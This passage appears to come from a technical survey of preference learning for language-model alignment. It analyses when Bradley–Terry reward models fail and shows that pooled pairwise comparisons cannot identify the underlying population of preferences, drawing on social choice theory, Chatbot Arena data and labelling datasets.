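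The log-odds are about 0.63 for each pair of neighbouring responses, so under Bradley–Terry the log-odds of A over C should be 1.26. The actual value is 0.81. Log-odds of 1.26 would require A to beat C about 78% of the time, which is impossible when only 70% of people belong to the group that favours A. The pooled win rate cannot exceed the larger group's share of the population, however far apart two responses are, while Bradley–Terry win rates keep rising toward 100% as score gaps add up.

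The consequences are much milder than in a three-way cycle. With equal sampling, the fitted scores are about 0.49, 0 and −0.49, which rank the responses in the order the majority prefers. The predicted win rates are 62% for neighbouring responses and 73% for the outer pair, each about three percentage points from the true rate.

| Population | Log-odds, A over B | Log-odds, B over C | Log-odds, A over C | Average divergence (nats) |
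|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.41 | infinite | 0.41 | 0.111 |
| Three-way cycle | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.057 |
| 70/30 groups | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.0024 |
| Reversed pair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Another measure of the failure is the largest error left in the log-odds when the scores are chosen to make that error as small as possible. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) defines a general distance of this kind, which is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. For three responses A, B and C, it is one third of the gap between the log-odds of A over C and the sum of the log-odds of A over B and B over C. It is 0.69 for the three-way cycle and 0.15 for the 70/30 groups.

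A single reward function can still fit some populations made up of different groups. If the groups with scores (4, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 4) were equally large, three equal scores would fit, as they do for the reversed-pair population. *MiCRo* (2025) proves that any single Bradley–Terry model has an irreducible error on a mixture of groups, however flexible the reward function, and that the lower bound on its loss grows with the differences between groups. But uncertainty about who is answering also adds to the loss, so a model can have a large loss on individual labels even when it predicts every pooled win rate correctly.

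### Reproducing only the majorities

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) use a weaker requirement in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. They define a reward function as capturing a population's preferences if, whenever a majority prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher score. The size of the majority and the formula that connects scores to win rates don't matter. They prove that, when there are no ties, such a function exists if and only if the population has no Condorcet cycle.

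No reward function can match a cycle of majority preferences, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. Without cycles or ties, the majority preferences put all the responses in order, and any scores that decrease along this order match them. Liu, Long and colleagues show that any longer Condorcet cycle implies a cycle of three responses, so checking triples is enough, as with the log-odds test.

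The theorem requires only that the scores match the majority preference between each pair of responses. If a population has a Condorcet cycle, no scores can do this, so none can reproduce the win rates either, under any formula in which the response with the higher score wins more often. The 60/40 population has no Condorcet cycle, and the scores 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C match its majority preferences, but no Bradley–Terry scores reproduce its win rates.

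Maximum likelihood may also fail to find suitable scores even when they exist. When all pairs are sampled equally often, the fit to the 60/40 population puts B above A. Liu, Long and colleagues describe five labellers, two of whom hold one ranking and three another, which is the 60/40 population with the responses renamed. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent the 70/30 groups exactly either, but its fit to them gets every majority right. Whether misspecification leads to a wrong ranking thus depends on the population, and sometimes on how the developer samples pairs.

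### How often cycles arise

Liu, Long and colleagues found by simulation that about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses produce a Condorcet cycle.

For larger sets of responses, they study a panel of m labellers, at least three, who independently draw complete rankings of n responses. In their first theorem, all n! rankings are equally likely, an assumption that voting theorists call impartial culture. In their second, the rankings come from the Plackett–Luce model, which they call the Luce model. Each response has a positive weight. A labeller fills first place with a probability proportional to the weights, then fills second place from the remaining responses by the same rule, and so on. All weights must lie between two fixed positive bounds. Under either assumption,

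$$P(\text{Condorcet cycle})\ge 1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$$

for positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. Under impartial culture, the same constants work for every panel size. In the Plackett–Luce case, they depend on the number of labellers and the bounds on the weights.

The probability of a cycle approaches 1 quickly as the number of responses grows. Three labellers have 6³ = 216 possible combinations of rankings of three responses, and 12 of these produce a cycle, so under impartial culture the probability is 1/18. With 300 responses, there are 100 separate triples. Because the rankings are random, the triples are independent, and the probability that none of them contains a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%.

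The panel's votes contain these cycles, but the population it was drawn from may have none. If a population's rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, the win rate of i over j is $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, where λ is a response's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log λ as the score, so the population passes the log-odds test and, if the weights differ, has no Condorcet cycle for any number of responses. The panel has cycles because a small panel's majority often differs from the population's. When 60% of a population prefers one response to another, a majority of three random people prefers the other response about 35% of the time.

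Adding labellers reduces such errors for any fixed set of responses, but the theorem keeps the number of labellers fixed while the number of responses grows. Liu, Long and colleagues justify this by noting that the number of labellers is finite in practice, whereas a language model can generate unlimited responses. This setup is reasonable for a small labelling team whose majority votes the developer wants to follow, but it doesn't show that a single reward function must misrepresent the majorities of a large population.

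Random rankings are also unlikely to resemble judgements of real responses. Under impartial culture, a page of gibberish is as likely to come first as a correct answer. Liu, Long and colleagues call the assumption strong and possibly unrealistic. The Plackett–Luce model allows for differences in quality but leaves out shared tastes. In that model, a person who ranks one long answer highly is no more likely than anyone else to rank other long answers highly.

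The economist Duncan Black showed that majority preferences contain no cycles if each person has an ideal point on a line, such as a preferred length, and likes options less the further they are from that point in either direction. Both running examples have this structure. The three-way cycle doesn't, because a third of its population likes a full page best, a single line next and a paragraph least. The 60/40 population has no cycles but still fails the log-odds test, so the absence of cycles isn't enough for the Bradley–Terry model to fit.

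When people weigh several features differently, there is no single line and cycles can occur. Liu, Long and colleagues cite earlier research that found them in real data. But the theorem requires only one cycle somewhere among the responses, perhaps among poor answers or near-copies that no developer would want to rank. A reward function that gets one of those majorities wrong may get nearly all the others right. The theorem therefore gives little indication of how often scores mislead in practice, which depends on real votes. (Liu, Long and colleagues also use the rarity of Condorcet winners in this setting to argue for a training method without a reward function.)

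### Votes in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two language models and vote for the better answer. Xing applied the log-odds test to a public set of 57,477 such contests between 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the contests, and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then kept the largest connected group, which had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Scores for 32 models have 31 independent gaps, so the data allowed 74 − 31 = 43 independent checks.

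Xing divided the observed log-odds into the part that scores can produce and a cyclic remainder. The remainder made up 4.2% of the total squared log-odds, weighted by the number of votes. With equal weights, the same measure is 100% for the three-way cycle and about 4.5% for the 70/30 groups.

Chance alone produces some cyclic remainder, because each pair has a limited number of votes. To find out how much, Xing fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the votes and used it to simulate 2,000 new sets of votes. The cyclic share in these simulations averaged 2.5% and was below 3.5% in 95% of them. A share at least as large as the observed one had a probability of 0.008. A likelihood-ratio test gave a probability of 0.007.

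The votes therefore violate the Bradley–Terry model, but only slightly. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per vote, or about 0.0024 nats, which is roughly the loss for the 70/30 groups. Some of this is sampling noise, and Xing's rough correction reduces the figure to 0.0013 bits. No individual cycle of three models stands out after allowing for the number of cycles examined, so the evidence comes from the total. The result held when Xing changed the minimum number of votes per pair to 50 or 200. It weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each model, which raised the probability to 0.06 on the same pairs, and it disappeared when Xing also lowered the minimum number of votes.

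The analysis also compares models, not responses to one prompt. Suppose everybody agrees about every answer, but one model is best at coding, another at mathematics and a third at writing. If each is also second-best in a different field, the votes can form a cycle because visitors ask different kinds of questions. A reward model could represent this pattern because it takes the prompt as an input. Xing notes that combining prompts and voters may have caused the cyclic remainder. The result is therefore good evidence that one number per model cannot fully explain the votes, but only indirect evidence about reward models. A direct test would need many labels for at least three responses to the same prompt.

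### Why labellers disagree

If labellers disagreed only because of random errors around shared scores, as the Bradley–Terry model allows, we would have little reason to expect opposed groups like those in the examples. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses: MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs and four labellers per pair, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 pairs and three to five labellers per pair. The paper counted a pair as diverging if labellers preferred different responses, unless every preference was slight or a tie. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out examples with high disagreement, so its users would have seen less division than the labellers expressed.

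Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging examples from each dataset and listed ten causes of divergence. Three of them then classified 50 more examples from each dataset to measure their agreement, which was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa just under 0.6 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). One example can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
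|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| One kind of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Compliance against refusal | 5% | 4% |
| Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, so the one-line, one-paragraph and one-page answers in the running examples are plausible. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences, not labelling errors, explain most disagreement. But they inferred the causes from the responses, and a labeller who chose the shorter answer may have done so for a reason other than length.

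The Bradley–Terry model can represent any single win rate other than 0 or 1, so disagreement about a pair does not by itself violate it. If a pair divides people evenly, the model only has to give both responses the same score. But Zhang and colleagues found that reward models gave the responses in divided pairs clearly different scores. They trained one model on HelpSteer2's five-point helpfulness ratings, after combining each response's ratings into one label. Its average score gap was 1.57 on pairs with high agreement, 1.22 on divided pairs and 0.86 on pairs that most labellers considered tied. They report the same tendency for Bradley–Terry models, even those trained on every individual label.

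This outcome is unsurprising for models trained on majority labels, which don't record how people divide. Models trained on every label receive that information, but their errors could still come from limited data or from the way a network generalises across prompts, so they don't show that the population fails the log-odds test. These datasets have only one pair per prompt, so they can't be used to determine whether it fails. However, opposed tastes are common enough in them to make failures plausible.

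### Limited attention

Cyclic remainders can also arise when all labellers want the same thing but cannot examine every response carefully. Xing models the log-odds of a comparison between i and j as

$$L_{ij}=\eta_{ij}+\beta_{ij}\,(R_i-R_j),$$

where R is the value that a labeller would assign after full consideration. The multiplier β, which is never negative, represents attention. If it is close to zero, people choose almost at random even when one response is much better, because they don't notice the difference. The term η covers influences other than value, such as the order of presentation or a habit of choosing the more familiar format. The model is inspired by the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of examining options against the effort.

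If attention is the same for every pair and η is zero, all gaps shrink or grow by the same factor and the log-odds still add up. When attention differs between pairs, they no longer do. In Xing's example, everyone would value A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0 after careful thought, but B and C are much easier to compare with each other than with A. This could happen if B and C are almost identical except for an obvious mistake in C, while A takes a different approach that labellers would have to check. With one choice of parameters, the win rates are about 60% for A over B, 60% for A over C and 88% for B over C.

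These numbers are close to the 60/40 population's win rates of 60%, 60% and 100%, and the fit makes the same error. With C at 0, it scores A at about 0.98 and B at about 1.11, although A is the best response and a majority chose correctly on every pair. A developer who saw only these win rates could not tell whether 40% of people really prefer B to A or whether everybody would choose A after a closer look.

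Xing proves that this ambiguity is general. If η can differ freely between pairs, any values R are compatible with any observed win rates. If η is zero, any values R that agree with the direction of every majority are compatible with the win rates, given suitable attention. Neither more labels of the same kind nor a larger reward model can resolve the ambiguity.

Differences in accuracy between people can have a similar effect. Xing reanalysed an experiment by Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017) in which 25 participants made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. Each choice had a correct answer, so values played no role. Each step in the true difference raised a participant's log-odds of picking the closer bar by between 0.45 and 2.70, depending on the participant. Pooling equal numbers of choices from participants at these two extremes would give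 log-odds of about 1.23 for one step and 1.76 for two, whereas additivity requires 2.46 for two. Pooling two groups with opposite tastes also makes the log-odds fall short of additivity.

In the same experiment, response times gave some information about how much the bars differed in closeness to the target, while a single choice revealed almost nothing about it. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing cautions that judging angles is not the same as judging text, and that response time also reflects how hard a comparison is.

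The catalogue of disagreements is some evidence that inattention is not the whole explanation, since differences in taste and ambiguous requests would divide even careful readers. But inattention may account for more than the 14% to 24% of cases that involve errors. A labeller without time to check the facts may choose by length or format, and the disagreement would then look like a difference in taste.

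A genuine Condorcet cycle among the win rates would be more informative, because it would require either real differences in values or influences, such as presentation order, that vary from pair to pair. If η is zero, unequal attention can weaken a shared preference but never reverse it, so every majority still favours the better response and no cycle can form. In Chatbot Arena, Xing finds an excess of cyclic information overall but no single cycle that stands out, so unequal attention, differences between prompts and differences between voters all remain possible causes of the excess.

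## Can two different populations produce the same pairwise comparisons?

Suppose every labeller reads carefully and answers from a settled ranking, and a developer knows every win rate for a prompt exactly. The win rates then contain no error from inattention or sampling, and the developer doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model to smooth the data. It is still unclear how many different populations could have produced those win rates.

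Most of the alignment methods that *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys, not just reward models, take only the population's pairwise preferences as input. None of these methods can tell apart two populations with the same win rates.

### Win rates and unknown shares

The n! shares in a preference distribution add up to 1, so n! − 1 of them are free. The table compares this number with the n(n − 1)/2 win rates and with the n − 1 free scores of a reward model.

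| Responses | Free scores | Win rates | Free shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 23 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 | 119 |
| 10 | 9 | 45 | 3,628,799 |

Each win rate is a sum of the population shares holding particular rankings, so it gives one linear equation. With two responses, the single win rate determines the whole preference distribution. With three, there are three equations for five unknowns, and many solutions usually remain, even though none of the equations is redundant. Doignon and Rexhep (2015) note in *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes* that the set of possible win rates for n responses has n(n − 1)/2 dimensions, one for each pair, so no equation ties one pair's win rate to the others.

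Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that two populations can have identical win rates and different first-choice shares. The simplest examples are populations in which every contest is a tie. So even though there are more win rates than the n − 1 free first-choice shares when there are three or more responses, a developer can't always recover those shares from the win rates.

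### Three populations with every pair tied

These include the reversed-pair population and the uniform population, in which all six rankings are equally common. A third example comes from a puzzle about buses, which *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) credits to the economist Gérard Debreu. Travellers can take a blue bus or one of two red buses, which are run by different companies. Half of the travellers prefer red to blue, and half prefer the first company's red bus to the second's. We can assume that these two preferences are independent. Every pair of buses then splits the travellers evenly. If the options were responses instead of buses, the red buses could be two nearly identical one-line answers and the blue bus a full-page answer.

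| Population | Rankings | First choices (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed pair | A, B, C and C, B, A, half each | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| Uniform | All six, one sixth each | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Buses (A and B red, C blue) | A, B, C; B, A, C; C, A, B; C, B, A, one quarter each | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |

Three equal Bradley–Terry scores fit all three populations perfectly, but the equal first-choice shares they suggest are right only for the uniform one.

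Kim and colleagues conclude that no procedure that takes only win rates as input can implement random dictatorship, a voting rule that picks one person at random and adopts that person's favourite. The rule selects each response with probability equal to the share of people who rank it first. Two populations can have the same win rates but different first-choice shares, so the procedure would have to give different outputs for the same input.

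### Bounds on first-choice shares

Tied win rates still rule out some populations. Write $p_{ABC}$ for the share of people who rank the responses A, B, C, and so on. If A ties with both B and C, then

$$p_{ABC}+p_{ACB}+p_{CAB}=\tfrac12,\qquad p_{ABC}+p_{ACB}+p_{BAC}=\tfrac12.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $p_{CAB}=p_{BAC}$. The equations for B and C give $p_{ABC}=p_{CBA}$ and $p_{ACB}=p_{BCA}$ in the same way. Each ranking is therefore as common as its reverse, so as many people rank A first as rank it last. If a share m of the population ranks A in the middle, A's first-choice share is (1 − m)/2. Since m can be anything from 0 to 1, the first-choice share can be anything from 0 to 1/2.

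In larger sets of responses too, a response A that ties every pairwise comparison can be the first choice of anywhere from none to half of the population. If half the population ranks A first and the other half holds the reverse ranking, every comparison is a tie. A also ties every comparison if it is in the middle of both rankings, but then it is nobody's first choice. A developer who sees only the ties can't tell these two populations apart.

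Ties are an extreme case, but lopsided comparisons can also be consistent with a wide range of populations. Suppose 65% of people prefer A to B, 65% prefer B to C, and 69% prefer A to C. These rates are close to those of the 70/30 groups, and both of the following populations, in which each person has a fixed ranking, produce them exactly.

| Ranking | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
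| A, B, C | 61% | 30% |
| A, C, B | 4% | 4% |
| B, A, C | 4% | 35% |
| C, A, B | 0% | 31% |
| C, B, A | 31% | 0% |
| First choices (A, B, C) | 65%, 4%, 31% | 34%, 35%, 31% |

In the first population, A is the clear favourite, although 31% of people rank it last. In the second, B is narrowly the most common first choice, and nobody ranks A last. A comfortably beats both alternatives in pairwise comparisons in both populations. A developer deciding whether one answer can serve everybody would want to know which population they have.

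In these two populations, the share of people who rank A first is at the lowest and highest possible values, 34% and 65%. The share can't exceed A's lowest win rate, 65%, because anyone who ranks A first also prefers it to every other response. It can't fall below 34% because 65% prefer A to B and 69% prefer A to C, so at least 65 + 69 − 100 = 34% must prefer A to both. With three responses, people who prefer A to B and B to C also rank A first, as do people who prefer A to C and C to B. The same subtraction gives a lower bound for each combination, and the largest of the three bounds applies.

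For more responses, linear programming, a standard method for maximising or minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints, can find the range. The unknowns are the n! shares, which must be non-negative, add up to 1 and reproduce every win rate. Maximising and then minimising A's first-choice share gives the two ends of the range. Every value in between is also possible, because mixing two populations with the same win rates preserves those win rates. The same method bounds any other sum of shares, such as the share of people who rank A last.

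Kim and colleagues describe the possible first-choice shares slightly differently. They group people by favourite response. Within each group, the favourite must win every comparison, and some set of rankings must be able to produce the group's win rates. The groups' win rates, weighted by group size, must add up to the observed ones. Kim and colleagues then use the set of shares that meet these conditions to decide how often a model should give each response.

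The obstacle to calculating exact bounds is the number of rankings, which reaches about 1.3 trillion for fifteen responses.

### Which win rates can a population produce?

Some tables of win rates can't come from any population of rankings. Consider the statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A". A person with a consistent ranking agrees with at least one of them and at most two. Averaging over the population gives

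$$1\le w_{AB}+w_{BC}+w_{CA}\le 2.$$

The upper limit is the triangle inequality, usually written as $w_{AB}+w_{BC}-w_{AC}\le 1$. If 80% of people prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, then at least 60% must prefer A to C. Win rates of 80% around a cycle of three add up to 2.4, which exceeds the maximum of 2, so no population of consistent rankings could produce them. A developer who found such a cycle would have to conclude that some individuals were inconsistent, or that different kinds of people had labelled different pairs.

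The limits also apply to people whose judgements fluctuate, provided each comparison reflects utilities drawn from the same distribution. Doignon and Rexhep cite a 1960 result that such random-utility models can generate exactly the win rates that mixtures of rankings can. Bradley–Terry is one of these models, so the inequality can't distinguish individuals whose judgements fluctuate from people who disagree with each other.

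For up to five responses, win rates between 0 and 1 come from some population if and only if every triple satisfies the triangle inequality. In the counts Doignon and Rexhep report, five responses need a minimum of 40 inequalities, of which 20 keep the win rates from being negative and the other 20 are triangle inequalities. For six responses, the minimum is 910, and only 70 of those are of these two kinds. The minimum is 87,472 for seven responses and at least 488 million for eight.

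A compact list of conditions for every n is unlikely to exist. Doignon and Rexhep explain that if the list's length grew only polynomially with n, P would equal NP, which most computer scientists consider false. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) reports that complete conditions are known only for small n. For large sets of responses, a violated triangle inequality proves that no population fits, but satisfying all of them doesn't prove that one does.

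The inequality also implies that some win rates determine the population completely. If the three win rates add up to exactly 2, everyone must agree with two of the three statements. Only the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B allow this. Only people with the first ranking reject "C is better than A", so their share is $1-w_{CA}$. The other two shares follow in the same way.

In the 60/40 population, the sum is 0.6 + 1 + 0.4 = 2, so only one population fits the win rates: 60% of people rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. The equal three-way mixture behind the Condorcet cycle also has a sum of 2, so its win rates determine it too. No Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce either population's win rates. Bradley–Terry fits the reversed-pair population perfectly, but the sum there is 1.5, and the share of people who rank each response first can vary as widely as tied win rates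 allow. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the comparisons determine the population.

If the sum is slightly below 2, the three main shares can still be estimated closely. For example, a sum of 1.95 means that exactly 5% of people hold one of the other three rankings, so each main share is uncertain by at most five percentage points.

### Opposite tastes cancel out

The ambiguity remains when the preference distribution covers reward functions instead of rankings. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, study this case for linear rewards. Each labeller has a vector of weights β on known features of a response, such as its length or politeness. Let d be the difference between the features of A and those of B. A labeller with weights β then prefers A with probability σ(β·d), and the pooled win rate is

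$$w(d)=\int\sigma(\beta\cdot d)\,f(\beta)\,d\beta,$$

where f is the distribution of weights in the population. Economists call this the random coefficients logit model and used it around 1980 to study demand for cars. The developer wants to recover f from one comparison per person, with an unlimited number of people.

Chidambaram and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general. Let half the population have the weights β and the other half the weights −β. Because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the win rate for any pair is

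$$\tfrac12\sigma(\beta\cdot d)+\tfrac12\sigma(-\beta\cdot d)=\tfrac12.$$

The result is the same for every β, including zero, so two groups with strong and opposite tastes produce the same comparisons as a population that is indifferent to everything.

Their proof treats an even split, but a short derivation extends it to all populations. The logistic function is one half plus an odd function, meaning one that changes sign when its input does:

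$$\sigma(z)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh(z/2).$$

Any distribution f is the sum of an even part, $\tfrac12[f(\beta)+f(-\beta)]$, and an odd part, $\tfrac12[f(\beta)-f(-\beta)]$. The hyperbolic tangent is odd, so its contributions at β and −β cancel when we integrate it against the even part. This leaves

$$w(d)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\int\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\beta\cdot d}{2}\Big)\,f_{\text{odd}}(\beta)\,d\beta.$$

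Pooled comparisons therefore reveal at most the odd part of the distribution, which records how far people with each taste outnumber people with the exact opposite taste. They don't reveal the combined size of the two groups.

Suppose 70% of people give A, B and C the scores 4, 2 and 0, while the other 30% give them 0, 2 and 4. These reward functions are opposites, apart from a constant that doesn't affect choices, so in the pooled comparisons the 30% cancel out an equal share of the larger group. A population in which 40% have the scores 4, 2 and 0 and 60% answer at random would therefore produce the same win rates. In both populations, A beats B in about 65% of comparisons (0.4 × 0.88 + 0.6 × 0.5 for the second). Even a developer who knew how strong the opposing tastes were could conclude only that between 0% and 30% of people prefer C to B and B to A.

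The argument works for any reward function and its negative, linear or not, and for any choice rule in which reversing the sign of the score gap swaps the two choice probabilities. Something similar happens when people choose by fixed rankings, because equal numbers of people with opposite rankings split every comparison evenly. With three responses, the win rates determine how much more common each ranking is than its reverse. They determine nothing else about the distribution, except for some limits that arise because no ranking's share can be negative. With four responses, there are 12 differences between a ranking's share and its reverse's share but only six win rates, so even the differences remain uncertain.

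Chidambaram and colleagues tested the problem in a simulation with 990 short phrases about behaviour, each scored on one of five personality traits. They assigned each simulated user one of three invented personalities. Two were exact opposites, each with probability 0.3, and the third had probability 0.4. Each user made a single choice between phrases. The derivation above implies that the resulting comparisons have the same distribution as if 60% of the users had chosen at random.

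The researchers then applied a method designed to discover the types and train a separate language model for each. On two-way comparisons, its models predicted the choices of the third personality with 65% accuracy but those of the opposed pair with only 52% and 55%. Models trained with the users' true types reached 71% for the third personality and 76% and 77% for the other two. The users' tastes could therefore be learned from data labelled by type, and the discovery method's failure on the opposed pair is consistent with the lemma. Its scores slightly above 50% on that pair may not reflect real information, because Chidambaram and colleagues scored each type with whichever model performed best on it.

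### Correlated tastes

One could try to avoid these ambiguities by assuming a simple form for the distribution. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues examine a natural candidate, the correlated probit model. Each person's utilities for the n responses come from a multivariate normal distribution with means μ and covariance matrix Σ, and the person picks the response with the higher utility. The covariances describe how tastes for different responses are related. For example, people who like one long answer may tend to like others. A developer who knew the covariances could use one of a person's choices to predict others.

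Under this model, the win rate of i over j is

$$w_{ij}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{s_{ij}}\right),\qquad s_{ij}^2=\Sigma_{ii}+\Sigma_{jj}-2\Sigma_{ij},$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A win rate determines only the ratio between the average utility gap and the spread of that gap across people. A small gap on which people nearly agree and a large gap on which they differ widely can look identical.

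Adding the same amount to all of a person's utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, doesn't change any of their choices. Fixing this shift and scale by convention leaves the model with n(n − 1)/2 + n − 2 parameters. For ten responses, that is 53 parameters but only 45 win rates. Assuming a normal distribution reduces the unknowns from millions to a few dozen, but the win rates still can't determine them all.

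Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that, for three or more responses and any means and covariances that satisfy their conventions, infinitely many other pairs of means and covariances give the same probability for every pairwise comparison. When all the means differ, their proof changes the means slightly, then adjusts the covariances so that the spread of each gap changes by the same factor as its mean. This keeps the ratio of mean to spread, and therefore the probability, the same for every comparison. If the changes are small enough, the covariance matrix remains valid.

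When the mean utilities are equal, every win rate is one half, whatever the covariances. If the three utilities are independent and equally variable, each response is the favourite of a third of the population. If A and B rise and fall almost together while C moves the opposite way, the first-choice shares approach a quarter, a quarter and a half, as in the bus population. If A and C move in opposite directions and B hardly varies, the shares approach those of the reversed-pair population. Assuming normally distributed utilities therefore doesn't rule out any of the three populations in the earlier table, although the last two are only limiting cases.

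### Can comparisons at least reveal the average reward?

A developer who has to choose one response for everybody may not need the whole distribution. Shirali and colleagues argue that the average reward across people is the natural target for a single model. Adding a constant to all the scores that one type of person gives changes none of that type's choices, so it shouldn't change the final ranking either. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards meet this requirement. Weighting everyone equally gives the average.

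A single win rate doesn't show which of two responses has the higher average reward. In one example, 90% of people score A higher than B by 0.5, while the other 10% find A offensive and score it lower by 10.5. A wins about 56% of comparisons, but B's average reward is higher by 0.6. A would also win about 56% of comparisons if everyone scored it higher than B by 0.24, but then A would have the higher average. Even unlimited labels for this pair couldn't distinguish the two populations.

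Under their general theorem, no algorithm that ranks responses by average reward from anonymous comparisons is guaranteed to beat random guessing by a fixed margin if the number of comparisons it requires may depend on the average rewards but not on how rewards vary between people. The theorem covers any set of two or more responses and any choice rule in which probabilities change continuously with rewards.

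One of their proofs starts with any population, multiplies everyone's rewards by a large number γ, and adds enough indifferent people that the original group makes up 1/γ of the total. The average rewards are unchanged, but each win rate is within 1/(2γ) of one half. With γ = 1,000, every win rate lies between 49.95% and 50.05%. For any fixed number of comparisons, a large enough γ makes the data practically indistinguishable from fair coin tosses.

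This appears to contradict what happens in the linear logit model. For small score gaps, σ(z) is approximately ½ + z/4, so when two responses have very similar features,

$$w(d)\approx\tfrac12+\tfrac14\,\bar\beta\cdot d,$$

where $\bar\beta$ is the average weight vector. Near ties therefore reveal the average weights, and from these a developer can calculate the average reward of any response. The average depends only on the odd part of the distribution, so the cancellation of opposite tastes doesn't affect it.

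In the example of the offensive response, suppose a milder version of A differs from B a tenth as much, so the gaps are 0.05 for the majority and −1.05 for the minority. The milder version wins 48.7% of comparisons against B, which correctly indicates that the average favours B. The minority's objection has more influence here because it isn't yet so strong that further dislike barely changes the choice probability.

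Both results hold because their assumptions differ in two ways. The theorem allows each type to assign any rewards to any responses, so a minority's objection need not weaken as a response becomes milder. For example, people might object just as strongly to one offensive word as to ten. The linear model rules this out because everyone's reward gap shrinks in proportion to the difference in features.

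The linear result also allows unlimited data, whereas the theorem requires a single number of comparisons that is enough for every population with the same average rewards. In a diluted population, the minority's gaps are γ times as large, so the approximation holds only for pairs that are correspondingly closer. Every win rate is then within 1/(2γ) of one half, so the number of labels needed to detect any preference grows at least in proportion to γ². Therefore, no sample size fixed in advance is enough for all populations, even though the average is identifiable in the linear model.

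In practice, near ties are an unreliable basis for measuring an average because labellers are most likely to overlook small differences. Under Xing's model of limited attention, the measured slope would then reflect attention as well as preference. The pairs must also differ slightly in every relevant direction. Liu and colleagues note that, for linear rewards, comparisons identify the weights only in directions that affect reward differences. If both responses to a prompt are always equally polite, comparing them can't reveal how much people value politeness.

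Even with perfect near ties, comparisons wouldn't reveal how much people differ. The 70/30 population and the population with 60% indifferent people have the same average weights and identical win rates. Suppose we use one feature that falls by one unit from A to B and again from B to C. Its weights are 2 and −2 in the first population and 2 and 0 in the second. The average is 0.8 in both, but the variance is 3.36 in the first and 0.96 in the second. Shirali and colleagues prove that no M-estimator can consistently estimate the variance of reward differences between people from anonymous comparisons. M-estimators, which include maximum likelihood, minimise an average loss over the data, and the population affects the expected loss only through the pooled win rates.

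## When are pooled comparisons enough?

Many different populations can usually produce the same win rates, so a developer who wants to recover the whole preference distribution has to assume something about the population. A strong enough assumption leaves only one population that fits each set of win rates, but the same win rates can imply very different populations under different assumptions.

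### Plackett–Luce populations

In a Plackett–Luce population with common scores r, the share of people who rank three responses A, B, C is

$$P(A,B,C)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}}\cdot\frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}}.$$

The win rates of such a population follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so maximum likelihood recovers the scores from unlimited labels. The scores then determine what share of the population holds each ranking. For ten responses, nine score gaps determine the shares of more than 3.6 million possible rankings.

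Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 75% prefer A to C, and two thirds prefer B to C. The odds are 3 to 2, 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, so the exponentiated scores are in the ratio 3:2:1. A ranks first in half of the rankings, and B ranks second in two thirds of those, so one third of people rank the responses A, B, C. The table compares this population with two others that have the same win rates.

| Ranking | Plackett–Luce | Second population | Third population |
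|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 33.3% | 26.7% | 51.7% |
| A, C, B | 16.7% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| B, A, C | 25.0% | 40.0% | 15.0% |
| B, C, A | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |
| C, A, B | 10.0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| C, B, A | 6.7% | 0% | 25.0% |
| First choices (A, B, C) | 50%, 33%, 17% | 35%, 40%, 25% | 60%, 15%, 25% |

A Bradley–Terry reward model fits all three populations perfectly. Applying a softmax to its scores gives the correct first-choice shares for the first population but not for the other two. A's actual share is the lowest that the win rates allow in one of those two and the highest in the other.

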